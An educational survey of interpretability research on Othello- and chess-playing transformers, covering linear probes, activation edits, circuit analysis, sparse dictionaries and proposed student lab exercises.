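A weak edit may do nothing, and a strong one may break the network, so most methods require trying several strengths. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) shows how to check whether an edit is too strong. The researchers edited a network that plans tours through 100 points and measured how far the activations moved. At the weakest setting, the change was 15% of the original activation's length, and the edited activation pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99). At the strongest setting, the figures were 50% and 0.90. A student can calculate both measures for Othello-GPT in a few lines of code.

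Comparing two methods fairly also requires controlling for side effects, because a method can appear better just by making stronger edits. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared edits to three language models while holding disruption to unrelated text constant. They tested directions ranging from one that separates two groups of activations well to the difference between the groups' averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading a concept was never the best for changing it. Edits worked better with directions closer to the difference in averages.

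The same comparison would make a good Othello exercise. Students could subtract the average activation when e3 is "yours" from the average when it is "mine", and test that direction against the probe's. To measure side effects, they could edit discs that don't affect the legal moves, as Baldwin did with A1, since any change in the predictions is then unwanted. A random direction of the same length is a useful control. The new direction may improve little on the probe's, which already works very well in standard Othello.

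A successful edit doesn't prove that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses, either. *MetaOthello* trained networks on mixtures of rule variants and used a probe fitted to one variant to edit boards in another. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. *MetaOthello* edited all eight layers at once and notes that this may push the network harder than necessary.

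Studies differ on how many layers an edit needs. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that the network repairs itself. Baldwin and Brodjian and colleagues succeeded by editing a single layer, perhaps because they tuned the strength of the edit or calculated the change needed to reach the new board.

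Researchers agree more about where to edit. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes there were close to their most accurate. Brodjian and colleagues got the best results from edits after the fourth and fifth layers, as did Baldwin.

Brodjian and colleagues also blocked attention to earlier moves in the later layers, to see when the network stops needing the history. Blocking it from the seventh layer onwards raised the prediction loss by only 0.013, from the sixth by 0.076, and from the fifth or earlier by more than 0.25. The network has apparently gathered most of the information it needs from earlier moves by the end of the fifth layer. An earlier edit competes with information still arriving from the original game, while a later one comes after the network has started to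 compute its moves.

### What an impossible position can prove

An edit can produce a board that no game could reach. Li and colleagues treat such boards as a demanding test, because no training game contained them, so the network cannot have memorized their legal moves. The low error on these boards suggests that the later layers apply something like the general rule for legal moves to whatever the internal board contains.

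Brodjian and colleagues checked this by searching exhaustively for a game that would lead to each edited board. In standard Othello, 441 of their 1,000 boards were reachable, 555 were not, and the search left four undecided. The linear edit scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones, and the other two methods also did about equally well on both. A class that needs reachable boards can't rely on turning over a disc in a real position. Checking that no discs are cut off from the rest, as Lee and colleagues do, is a much weaker test than finding a game that leads to the board.

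A model's response to an impossible board may not show how it works in normal play. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common editing methods often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, for example when later layers ignore the difference. But an edit can also change the output through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on real inputs.

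A small constructed example has two classes, A and B, and three units that feed into the final score. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation changed the answer to A. In one of the two cases, however, the only active unit was one that never fires for a real example of either class, so the edit produced the expected answer through a unit the network doesn't normally use to recognise A.

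A hidden pathway is an unlikely explanation for the Othello results as a whole, because it would have to produce the right set of legal moves by accident for almost all of 1,000 different boards. Grant and colleagues accept that a large enough set of tests can be enough for many practical purposes. A hidden pathway is more likely to mislead a student who tries one edit, sees the expected move and stops there.

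No game produces an impossible board, so students can't compare an activation edited to represent one with a natural activation. Hazineh and colleagues made the comparison possible by taking a position with two possible next moves, running the network on one, and editing its activation to represent the board after the other. Running the network on the second move then gives the scores the edit should produce and a natural activation to compare with the edited one. Students can check how far apart the two activations are and whether the same neurons fire. They shouldn't expect a perfect match, since an activation may also carry information about which move came last.

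## How the model works out the board and chooses moves

The edits show that Othello-GPT's later layers use the internal board, but not how the earlier layers compute it. A programmer would take the board after one move and update it for the next. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this, one for each move of a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. Each layer can use only the output of earlier layers, so when the network works out the board at move 20, it has only partly finished versions of the earlier boards.

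Students can use linear directions to find out what the network does instead. Most studies of this question count layers and attention heads from zero, so Othello-GPT's layers run from 0 to 7.

### Splitting a probe's score into parts

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a linear probe's score is a sum too:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot e + \sum_{h} w \cdot a_h + \sum_{n} g_n\,(w \cdot o_n)$$

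Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $e$ is the starting vector and $a_h$ is the output of head $h$. Neuron $n$ adds its activation $g_n$ times its output vector $o_n$. The formula leaves out constant bias terms. By the end of layer 4, 40 heads and 10,240 neurons have added to the stream, and a student can rank them all by how much each one moved the score for D3 towards "mine".

The softmax depends only on the differences between a square's three scores, so adding the same vector to all three probe directions doesn't change its output. The "mine" direction therefore means little by itself. Lee and colleagues subtract the mean from their probe directions before comparing them. For colour, the simplest choice of $w$ is the "mine" direction minus the "yours" direction. For emptiness, Nanda subtracts the average of "mine" and "yours" from "empty", though he calls this "janky".

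In one position, Nanda found that the MLP layers added almost nothing to the colour scores of most squares but a lot to the scores of squares the opponent had just captured. He guessed that the MLPs compute captures and the attention heads gather the results.

This kind of attribution shows which part of the model wrote something to the residual stream, but not what activated that part or whether later layers would compensate if it were removed. A student therefore has to repeat the attribution on the part's own inputs, then test the result by switching the part off.

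### Which squares are empty

Empty squares are the easiest case, because the heads in layer 0 only have to broadcast which moves the players have made.

Nanda and colleagues checked this first from the weights alone. They took the starting vector for each move $m$ and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, which gives the vector that the head writes into a later position when it attends to that move:

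$$\text{PLAYED}_h(m) = \text{Emb}[m]\; V_h\, O_h$$

They then compared this vector with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. Since "played" is the opposite of "empty", the cosine similarity should be close to −1. The average over the 60 squares was −0.862. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a similarity within 0.1 of zero, so this is a strong match. Read literally, the paper's formula selects the weakest match because it takes the maximum over the eight heads, so a student should probably look for the most negative value instead.

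The second check used probe accuracy on 1,000 test games. A probe that only separates empty squares from full ones was 76.8% accurate before layer 0's attention heads and 98.9% accurate after them. The first figure is close to what we should expect, because the starting vector contains only the latest move and its place in the list. Guessing that the centre and the latest move's square are full, and that all other squares are empty up to move 30 and full after that, would be right about 77% of the time.

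For the third check, Nanda and colleagues took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and, in each, replaced A4 with another move that kept the game legal. They measured how much each layer 0 head changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. Some heads responded only when one player had made the move, and others only when the opponent had.

The working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* follows the same computation step by step and would convert easily into a class exercise. It starts from one square, B3, which a player fills on move 30 of a particular game:

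1. Project the stream onto the "B3 is empty" direction after every layer. The score drops at move 30, and this is already clear after layer 0.
2. Split layer 0's contribution into its parts. At later moves the attention heads supply the information, but at move 30 itself it comes mainly from the MLP.
3. Split the MLP into neurons. A single one, neuron 1442, accounts for most of the effect, and it fires only when B3 is the latest move.
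4. Trace that neuron's input. It comes almost entirely from the starting vector, and the attention heads contribute little.

The note's author found one such "move detector" for each of the 60 playable squares and checked them by hand in 20 games. Their purpose is unclear, because the starting vector already identifies the latest move. For squares filled earlier, head 2 carries the information forward by one move and head 3 by two. Other heads attend to moves further back, but the author did not check that part, so a class could check it.

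Neurons that raise a move's score are easy to mistake for neurons that mark a square as empty. Nanda once found layer 4 neurons that seemed dedicated to marking squares as empty, which made no sense because layer 0 already does this. He had trained his probe on the residual stream after layer 6, where the network is already computing its move scores. Only empty squares can be legal moves, so the probe's "empty" directions had partly lined up with the directions that raise a move's score. The neurons matched these score directions more closely than they matched the probe's, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. Students studying empty squares are therefore better off training the probe on an early layer.

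### Heads that follow one player

Many heads attend only to every other move. Because the players normally alternate, such a head follows one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues list layer 0 heads 1, 3 and 8 as attending to "your" moves and heads 4 and 7 as attending to "my" moves. They must be counting from one, since each layer has only eight heads. Counting from zero, the "your" heads are 0, 2 and 7 and the "my" heads are 3 and 6, which agrees with the attention patterns in the working note. The note's closing summary lists head 5 instead of head 6, which is probably a mistake.

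The heads' names can also mislead. The "your" heads attend to moves one, three or five steps back. The player who moves next made those moves, and the board labels call that player's discs "mine". It is safer to describe the heads by whether they attend to moves an odd or an even number of steps back.

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, Maar (2025) found that most of the network's heads belong to one of these two types. The heads usually give less attention to moves further back, and their attention patterns hardly change from game to game. This makes the attention layers easier to study than those of a language model, since each head computes roughly the same weighted sum every time. After a pass, however, a head that selects moves by whether they are an odd or even distance back will attend to the wrong player's moves.

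### Discs that have just flipped

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move flipped. Its F1 score was about 75% at the first layer they tested and peaked at 97%.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. If the edit works, the network should predict moves as though the disc had kept its old colour. The average error was 0.486, against 1.686 for the null intervention, so the edit removed 71% of the errors. The linear colour edits removed about 96%, but the two tests used different cases.

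A "flipped" direction is surprising at first because it represents the difference between two successive boards, which would be most useful to a program that updates the board move by move. The network can't do that over a whole game, so Nanda and colleagues treat the finding as a hint about how the rest of the computation works.

Subtracting the "flipped" direction may partly be an ordinary colour edit, because that direction may overlap with the "yours" direction. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who has just moved, so it is always "yours" unless there is a pass. For one of the plots, Maar removed this overlap by making the two directions perpendicular. A student could repeat the edit with the adjusted direction and see how much of the effect remains.

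### Reading a neuron's weights as a board

Each neuron has a vector of input weights, which determines what activates it, and a vector of output weights, which it adds to the stream. Both have 512 numbers, like the probe's directions, so a student can compute the cosine similarity between a neuron's input weights and the probe's direction for each square, then draw the 64 results as a board. A second board, made the same way from the output weights, shows what the neuron adds to the stream.

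Neuron 1393 in layer 5, which led Nanda to the player-relative labels, is a good first example. Its input weights match a diagonal on which C0 is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine", the same pattern he had found by averaging boards. Its output raises the model's score for playing C0.

This picture simplifies what the neuron does. The probe's directions account for 64% of the neuron's input weights, so it may respond to other things as well. Nanda plotted its activation with and without the diagonal pattern. Nearly all high activations had the pattern, but so did many positions where the activation was negative. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D1, which can't be a legal move because there is a disc on it. A class would benefit from making the same plot, since students who looked only at the neuron's weights might conclude that three squares explain everything it does.

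### Legal moves before the finished board

In the simplest account, the network's early layers work out the board and its later layers use it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the earliest layer where a probe reads all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer where the top predictions are exactly the legal moves. To get predictions from a middle layer, they applied the network's final output matrix to the residual stream at that layer.

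From about move 30, the model sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. One possible reason is that identifying legal moves takes less information by then. There are fewer empty squares, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a rough rule about its neighbours may be enough.

Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, because one wrong disc in a far corner means the board counts as unfinished. Nanda and colleagues therefore also tried requiring only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make the current moves legal. Even by these looser standards, the model often found the legal moves before it had worked out the board. Late in the game, guessing could explain some of this. With three empty squares left, two of them legal, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of picking the right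 pair. As a control, a student could score a simple rule, such as choosing the empty squares that are most often legal at that stage of the game, and see how much of the late-game result it reproduces.

Even the early layers contain a rough prediction of the next move. Applying the final output matrix after the first layer gave an illegal top move 21.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a randomised network. This error rate fell at every layer, to 0.1% after the last. So the network seems to refine the board and the moves at the same time.

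Edits to the internal board after move 30 still change the predictions correctly, so the network still uses the board at that stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that simple rules give an early answer which later layers improve using the board. They could not tell whether the drop in probe accuracy late in the game is a cause or an effect of these shortcuts. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the predictions also get worse during the game, with the total probability of illegal moves rising to 7.1% at move 58.

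### A bag of local rules

The 2024 report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, by Lin and colleagues, proposes that the network works out the board by combining many independent rules rather than by following one compact procedure. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is usually but not always right. Part of the evidence is a rule that a working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces in detail.

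At the sixth move of one game, the probe could not classify C4 as "mine" or "yours" from the stream after layer 0, but it correctly classified C4 as "yours" after layer 1. Layer 1's MLP caused this change. One of the main neurons involved, neuron 421, pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if B4 and C4 are both occupied and a player has just played A4. In this notation the letters mark rows, so the three squares lie directly below A4.

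The rule is only approximate, because a disc on A4 may trap discs along its row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. In 13 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 was not "yours" after A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one was "mine". The neuron fired anyway and pushed the model's internal board toward the wrong state. Later layers corrected the error by layer 4.

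These misfires are the best evidence for the heuristics account, because a neuron that had computed the flips exactly would not have fired in those games. The rule also depends on information available early, since layer 0 already computes which squares are full, while most colours are still uncertain. Three attention heads supply information about whether B4 has appeared in the move list, and a neuron in layer 0 uses it to block neuron 421 when B4 is empty. The note doesn't explain how an empty C4 has the same effect.

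The rule accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change in C4's reading in the original example. Two similar neurons supply another 30% of the MLP's direct contribution. Partly explaining one square is far from explaining the whole board, and the note leaves the general claim as a conjecture.

The evidence is broader for legal moves. A move in a corner can trap a run of one to six discs in any of three directions, which makes 18 patterns. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns for the whole board. They found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect 75% of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. Each of these neurons corresponds to a single move but may detect several patterns. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15 points,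 perhaps because those neurons even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside the rules. They also note that the network may be much too large for its task. A smaller one might not have room for so many special cases. There is a separate dispute over whether a board assembled from such rules counts as a world model.

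### Copying colours from earlier moves

According to Maar's thesis, the attention heads play a larger part in working out colours. In what Maar calls the Previous Color Circuit, the heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions in the move list, and the MLP adds the new disc and makes the flips.

When a head copies a disc's label from an earlier move, it has to allow for the change of turn. One move earlier, it was the other player's turn, so a disc that was "mine" then is "yours" now. The head therefore has to reverse the label if it looks back an odd number of moves and keep it if the number is even. When Maar multiplied the probe's directions by the heads' weights, the results largely matched this prediction. The "flipped" direction had the largest effect on the colour the heads wrote. Since the heads also favour recent moves, they roughly copy the colour a disc had when it last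 flipped.

In Maar's example, the network has the wrong colour for D3 two moves after the square flipped. At the next move, the heads in layer 1 correct the error by copying the colour from the flip. That move then flips D3 again, and a single neuron in layer 1's MLP writes both "flipped" and "yours" for the square.

To measure how much this explains, Maar kept only the parts of the stream along the "flipped", "mine" and "yours" directions, plus an average activation, and passed them through the attention layers in 64,000 games. The probe's readings of this output matched its readings of the real attention output on 81.8% of the occupied squares. With the "flipped" direction as the only input, they matched on 76.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The match reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square, but Maar considers the circuit only a rough approximation.

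Maar then tested a theory of how the MLPs flip discs. Each rule in the theory names a disc that is already "yours", a direction, and the exact number of "mine" discs to flip before reaching it. Maar matched neurons to these rules by their average activation over 10,000 games. In the main test, Maar worked out which rules applied to a move, left the matching neurons alone and fixed all the others in that layer at their average values. If the theory were right, the discs should still have flipped correctly. In most layers, the result was no better than when Maar fixed every neuron. The result was better only in the later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that most were left alone.

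Maar regards this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, and warns that the code may contain a bug. It is even weaker evidence against the heuristics account. Neuron 421 responds only to whether two squares are full, whatever their colours, so it doesn't fit the exact rules that Maar tested. The experiment also disables any neurons that normally correct other neurons' mistakes, and those corrections are essential if the rules are often wrong. The result does show that a few convincing neurons are a poor basis for a theory of the whole layer. Maar's own lesson was to pick rules at random and check them on examples before building a large experiment.

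Maar also reports an unexplained result. Just before the last MLP, Maar replaced the entire stream with the sum of the stream after layer 0 and the output of the last layer's attention heads. The rate of illegal top predictions rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. Most of what the last MLP needs from the middle layers apparently reaches it through those heads.

### Searching for rules automatically

Studying neurons one at a time is slow. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. Each tree checks up to four conditions in a row, such as whether D1 is "yours" or whether the last move flipped E2. They used 6,000 games and gave the trees the state of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped.

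Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation becomes a list of conditions joined by "and". Joining the paths with "or" gives a readable description of the neuron. A student can then enter a pattern, such as C0 empty, D1 "yours" and E2 "mine", and get a list of the neurons whose descriptions match.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Setting those neurons to their average values instead caused a sharp drop in accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

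In a finer test, the researchers checked whether the model uses the neurons for the patterns in their descriptions. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

| Effect on the move | All squares, matching pattern | All squares, other pattern | 48 outer squares, matching pattern | 48 outer squares, other pattern |
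|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

According to the abstract, the effect is roughly five to ten times stronger for the matching pattern. That ratio holds for the stricter thresholds on the 48 outer squares, but the average fall in probability is only about twice as large. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must support it too. Dropout may be one reason, since Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with it and Nanda notes that it encourages backup mechanisms.

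Singh and colleagues also tested whether the stream holds a second copy of the board, and this test is worth repeating. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they treat as chance for three states. But always answering "empty" would score 47%, so unless they balanced the three states, the new probe probably didn't fit properly.

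### Sparse dictionaries

Probes and decision trees find only features that a researcher has thought to describe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write this as

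$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, $b$ is a constant, and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given activation. The method should help if the network packs several features into each neuron, since each feature can then have its own entry.

The results on full-sized Othello networks are mixed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries to trace circuits without activation patching, but presents only a few representative cases with clean structures. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) trains autoencoders on the residual stream of an eight-layer network built for the study. Cao and colleagues used the distance between successive activations to detect illegal moves. A random illegal move scored higher than a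 random legal one about 68% of the time, and about 75% of the time with the best of eight kinds of autoencoder. Picking the best of eight makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

Zhiyuan Zhang's UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, goes further by using a smaller network, with six layers and 128 numbers per activation, that plays on a six-by-six board. Zhang trained an autoencoder for each layer's residual stream and a transcoder for each MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and reproduces its output through a sparse dictionary, so its entries describe steps of the computation. With any one of these replacements, the network's legal-move accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, close to the original 99.62%. A feature that nobody can explain is therefore less likely to be a product of poor training.

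Zhang next fitted decision trees to predict when each feature was active, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. These are the features that a tree explained with an F1 score above 0.99:

| Layer | Transcoder | Share | Autoencoder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 of 258 | 58.1% | 221 of 617 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 74 of 444 | 16.7% | 201 of 714 | 28.2% |
| 2 | 67 of 647 | 10.4% | 137 of 663 | 20.7% |
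| 3 | 44 of 896 | 4.9% | 54 of 351 | 15.4% |
| 4 | 22 of 542 | 4.1% | 47 of 460 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 53 of 2,938 | 1.8% | 280 of 4,108 | 6.8% |

Early features are often very simple. One in layer 0 is active until a player fills either of two particular squares. The thesis concludes that deeper layers contain more complex features, which seems right for the middle of the network. In the last layer, though, the share of fully explained features is low partly because the autoencoder has many more features in total. It has more fully explained features there than in layer 0. Zhang also found that more powerful classifiers helped little, and that the list of 700 facts was the main limitation.

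The trend appears to conflict with the finding by Singh and colleagues that rules are most common in layers 5 and 6. But the two networks differ in depth, and the scores measure different things. Zhang's trees predict whether a feature is on, while the main trees of Singh and colleagues predict how strongly a neuron is active, which is harder. Because of this difference in difficulty, the higher scores in the thesis don't establish its claim that packed neurons limited the earlier study.

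Zhang tested some features by changing them in one 32-move game. In the clearest case, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer 0 features, one for the move just played and one for a different move. The total probability of moves legal only after the different move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, while that of moves legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. A board edit in layer 4 was less complete, raising moves legal only on the altered board from 0.02% to 7.4% but lowering moves legal only on the real board only from 25.7% to 21.8%. All six experiments used this game, so they show that some features affect the predictions but not how many do.

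### Lab sessions and term projects

The empty-square circuit fits well into a single lab session. Students need only the released network, an early-layer probe and a few matrix products, and they know the right answer before they start. Drawing the weights of neuron 1393 as a board is similarly quick, and plotting its activations gives students a reason to doubt the simple interpretation the drawing suggests. Comparing the layers at which the board and the moves become correct takes a little longer because it requires a probe for every layer.

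For a first look at colours, Nanda suggests following the probe's reading of a centre square that flips many times, after every layer and move. Students can guess at the rules involved without having to prove them. Singh and colleagues provide a Colab notebook for looking up and switching off neurons, so a class can test one pattern without training any decision trees.

Students would need an academic term to explain how the network works out a square's colour. One manageable project would be to choose a single square, find the neurons that affect the probe's reading of its colour, and measure how much of that reading they explain across many games. Another would be to repeat Maar's failed test with looser rules and on only one square, since Maar recommends working on a smaller scale.

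Sparse dictionaries also suit a term project. Zhang used single A6000 graphics cards, which many departments can afford, but the training is sensitive to its settings. With the optimiser's usual momentum setting, too many features stopped activating and accuracy fell by about a percentage point. Students could start from the six-by-six network and try to explain the features that the 700 facts do not explain, since a program can check each new description against any number of games.

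## Chess models: piece types, player skill and a harder board

Students who have probed and edited Othello-GPT can repeat both exercises on a network trained on lists of chess moves, reusing much of the code. But a chess position takes more labels to describe, and the evidence that chess networks use their internal boards is more mixed than it is for Othello networks.

### What chess adds

A chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour. An Othello square has three. For activations of 512 numbers, a linear probe for one chess square needs 13 × 512 = 6,656 weights. Probing all 64 squares takes 425,984 weights, more than four times as many as in Othello.

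Chess pieces also move, so a square can fill and empty many times, unlike in Othello. Even whether a square is occupied therefore depends on the order of the moves.

Legal moves in chess depend on the history of the game as well as the position. Castling, in which the king and a rook move together, is legal only if neither has moved before. Suppose a game begins 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Rg1 Rg8 3.Rh1 Rh8 4.Ng1 Ng8. Every piece is back where it started and White moves next, but neither player can castle on the king's side. En passant, a special pawn capture, is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares. A probe could read all 64 squares correctly without showing whether castling or en passant is allowed.

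Chess databases usually store games as text in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the format of the example above. "Nf3" gives the type of piece (N for knight) and the square it lands on, but not the square it came from. Toshniwal and colleagues used a notation that gives both squares but not the piece, so the same move is written g1f3. The notation therefore changes what the network has to work out.

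Most chess networks learn from human games, whose players differ in strength. Online databases often include each player's Elo rating, an estimate of strength based on past results, so students can probe a network for player skill as well as board state.

### Karvonen's network

Probes and edits worked less well on the Othello championship model than on the synthetic one, so it was unclear whether a network needs artificial games to form a good internal board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model was trained on too few games. Karvonen therefore downloaded 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two human Othello collections.

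The networks have the same width as Othello-GPT and treat each character of the PGN text as a token. The vocabulary has 32 characters, and the input can hold 1,023 of them, enough for about 92 turns by each player. Karvonen trained one network with eight layers and 25 million weights, and another with 16 layers and 50 million. Training the smaller one took 72 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Karvonen also checked a sample of 100 games for memorisation, and by the tenth turn none still matched a game in the training data.

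The win rates below are against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, rated around 1300, and count a draw as half a win. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Legal moves | Win rate | Best board probe | Best skill probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.6 | 46 | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers | 99.8 | 64 | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, randomised | – | – | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| 16 layers, randomised | – | – | 74.7 | 69.3 |

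So a network can form an accurate internal board from human games. This doesn't show why the Othello championship model did worse, because chess and Othello differ in more than the number of games available.

The board probes' accuracy is an average over squares. If errors were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would classify every square correctly in about 77% of positions, and one with 99.1% accuracy in about 56%. Errors probably cluster in unusual positions, which would raise both figures, so students should count fully correct boards directly.

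Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller network and at layer 12 in the larger one. If the larger network worked out the board as quickly as possible and then chose a move, accuracy should have peaked there by about layer 6 too. Karvonen suggests that the larger network instead computes many things in parallel. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm to explain how a network trained on PGN text computes the board, a question Karvonen left open.

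### Which characters to probe

In Othello, every token is a complete move. In PGN text, a move takes several characters, and the student has to choose where to read the activations. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post about the same project, gives the answer. The probe for White's turns uses the full stop after each move number, and the probe for Black's turns uses every even-numbered space. In the text `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6`, this works out as follows:

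| Character | Next to move | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop after 1 | White | White's turns |
| Space before e5 | Black | Black's turns |
| Space before 2 | White | not used |
| Full stop after 2 | White | White's turns |
| Space before Nc6 | Black | Black's turns |

"Even" is correct only if you count the spaces from zero, as Karvonen's public code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, does. A student who counts from one will pick the spaces before the move numbers, where White moves next. The labels are also easy to misalign, because the code switches to the new board at the space after a move. The last character of "Nf3" therefore still has the label for the board before the knight moved.

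Karvonen kept the labels white and black but fitted separate probes for the two players' turns, as Nanda first did in Othello. The blog post reports accuracies between 98.0% and 99.2% for the trained networks with separate probes, while a single linear probe for both players' turns reached only 86%. This suggests that the chess models, like the Othello model, represent pieces relative to the player whose turn it is, although the evidence is one comparison. A single probe reached only about 75% in Othello. It probably does better in chess because a piece's location often indicates its colour, as with a pawn on a2, which is almost always white.

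The reason for using player-relative labels is also slightly weaker in chess. Swapping the colours and the turn keeps the legal moves the same in Othello, but in chess the board must also be flipped top to bottom, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. A network that stores pieces as mine and yours therefore still has to track which colour it is playing.

*ChessGPT* (Gillin, 2026) reports extremely accurate probes for piece locations, but that accuracy does not by itself contradict the parity result. For this personal project, Gillin trained a network with about 88 million weights on roughly 40,000 games and fitted one probe per layer to both players' moves. Each probe makes 768 yes-or-no predictions, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. At most 32 of the correct answers are yes, so always predicting "no" would be right at least 95.8% of the time.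 Students who use yes-or-no labels should report the F1 score or convert the predictions into a board.

Gillin's reconstructed boards are more informative. Most were perfect, but some were badly wrong, with white pawns on the first and eighth ranks, where no pawn can stand. In one position the white king had moved from e1 to f1, but the occupancy probe still marked e1 as occupied and f1 as empty. Gillin also probed for castling rights and en passant. The en passant probe worked best in the early layers and got worse in later ones, which makes sense because the right to capture en passant depends mainly on the latest move.

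### Probing and changing player skill

A network that predicts human moves can benefit from estimating the players' skill. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on a randomised network. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe could not be far off.

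Karvonen then changed the task to classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, which gave the skill results in the table above. Probes on a randomised network still reach about 70% accuracy, so simple features of the text must carry some information about skill. Skill was easiest to read at the last layer, unlike the board.

To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the difference should make the network play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. Karvonen played 5,000 games against Stockfish under each condition, starting either normally or after 20 random moves:

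| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses are weak evidence by themselves, because an edit that merely disrupted the network could also make it play badly, even though Karvonen kept at least 98% of moves legal. The gains are harder to explain as disruption, particularly after random moves. A game that starts with 20 random moves looks like one between weak players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network may then predict weak moves, and the edit partly reverses this.

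The difference in averages worked better than the skill probe's directions in every test, as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison on language models. The probe's directions raised the eight-layer network's win rate after random moves to only 24.7%.

### Deleting a piece

For the board edits, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the program's board. If the piece was a white pawn on c2, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn" on c2 from the residual stream and left the PGN text alone. The network then generated five moves, and each counted as a success if it was legal with the pawn gone. Over 5,000 positions, the shares of legal moves were:

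| Network | Edited, piece deleted | Unedited, piece deleted | Edited, original board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 90.4% | 41.0% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 92.0% | 40.5% | 85.4% |

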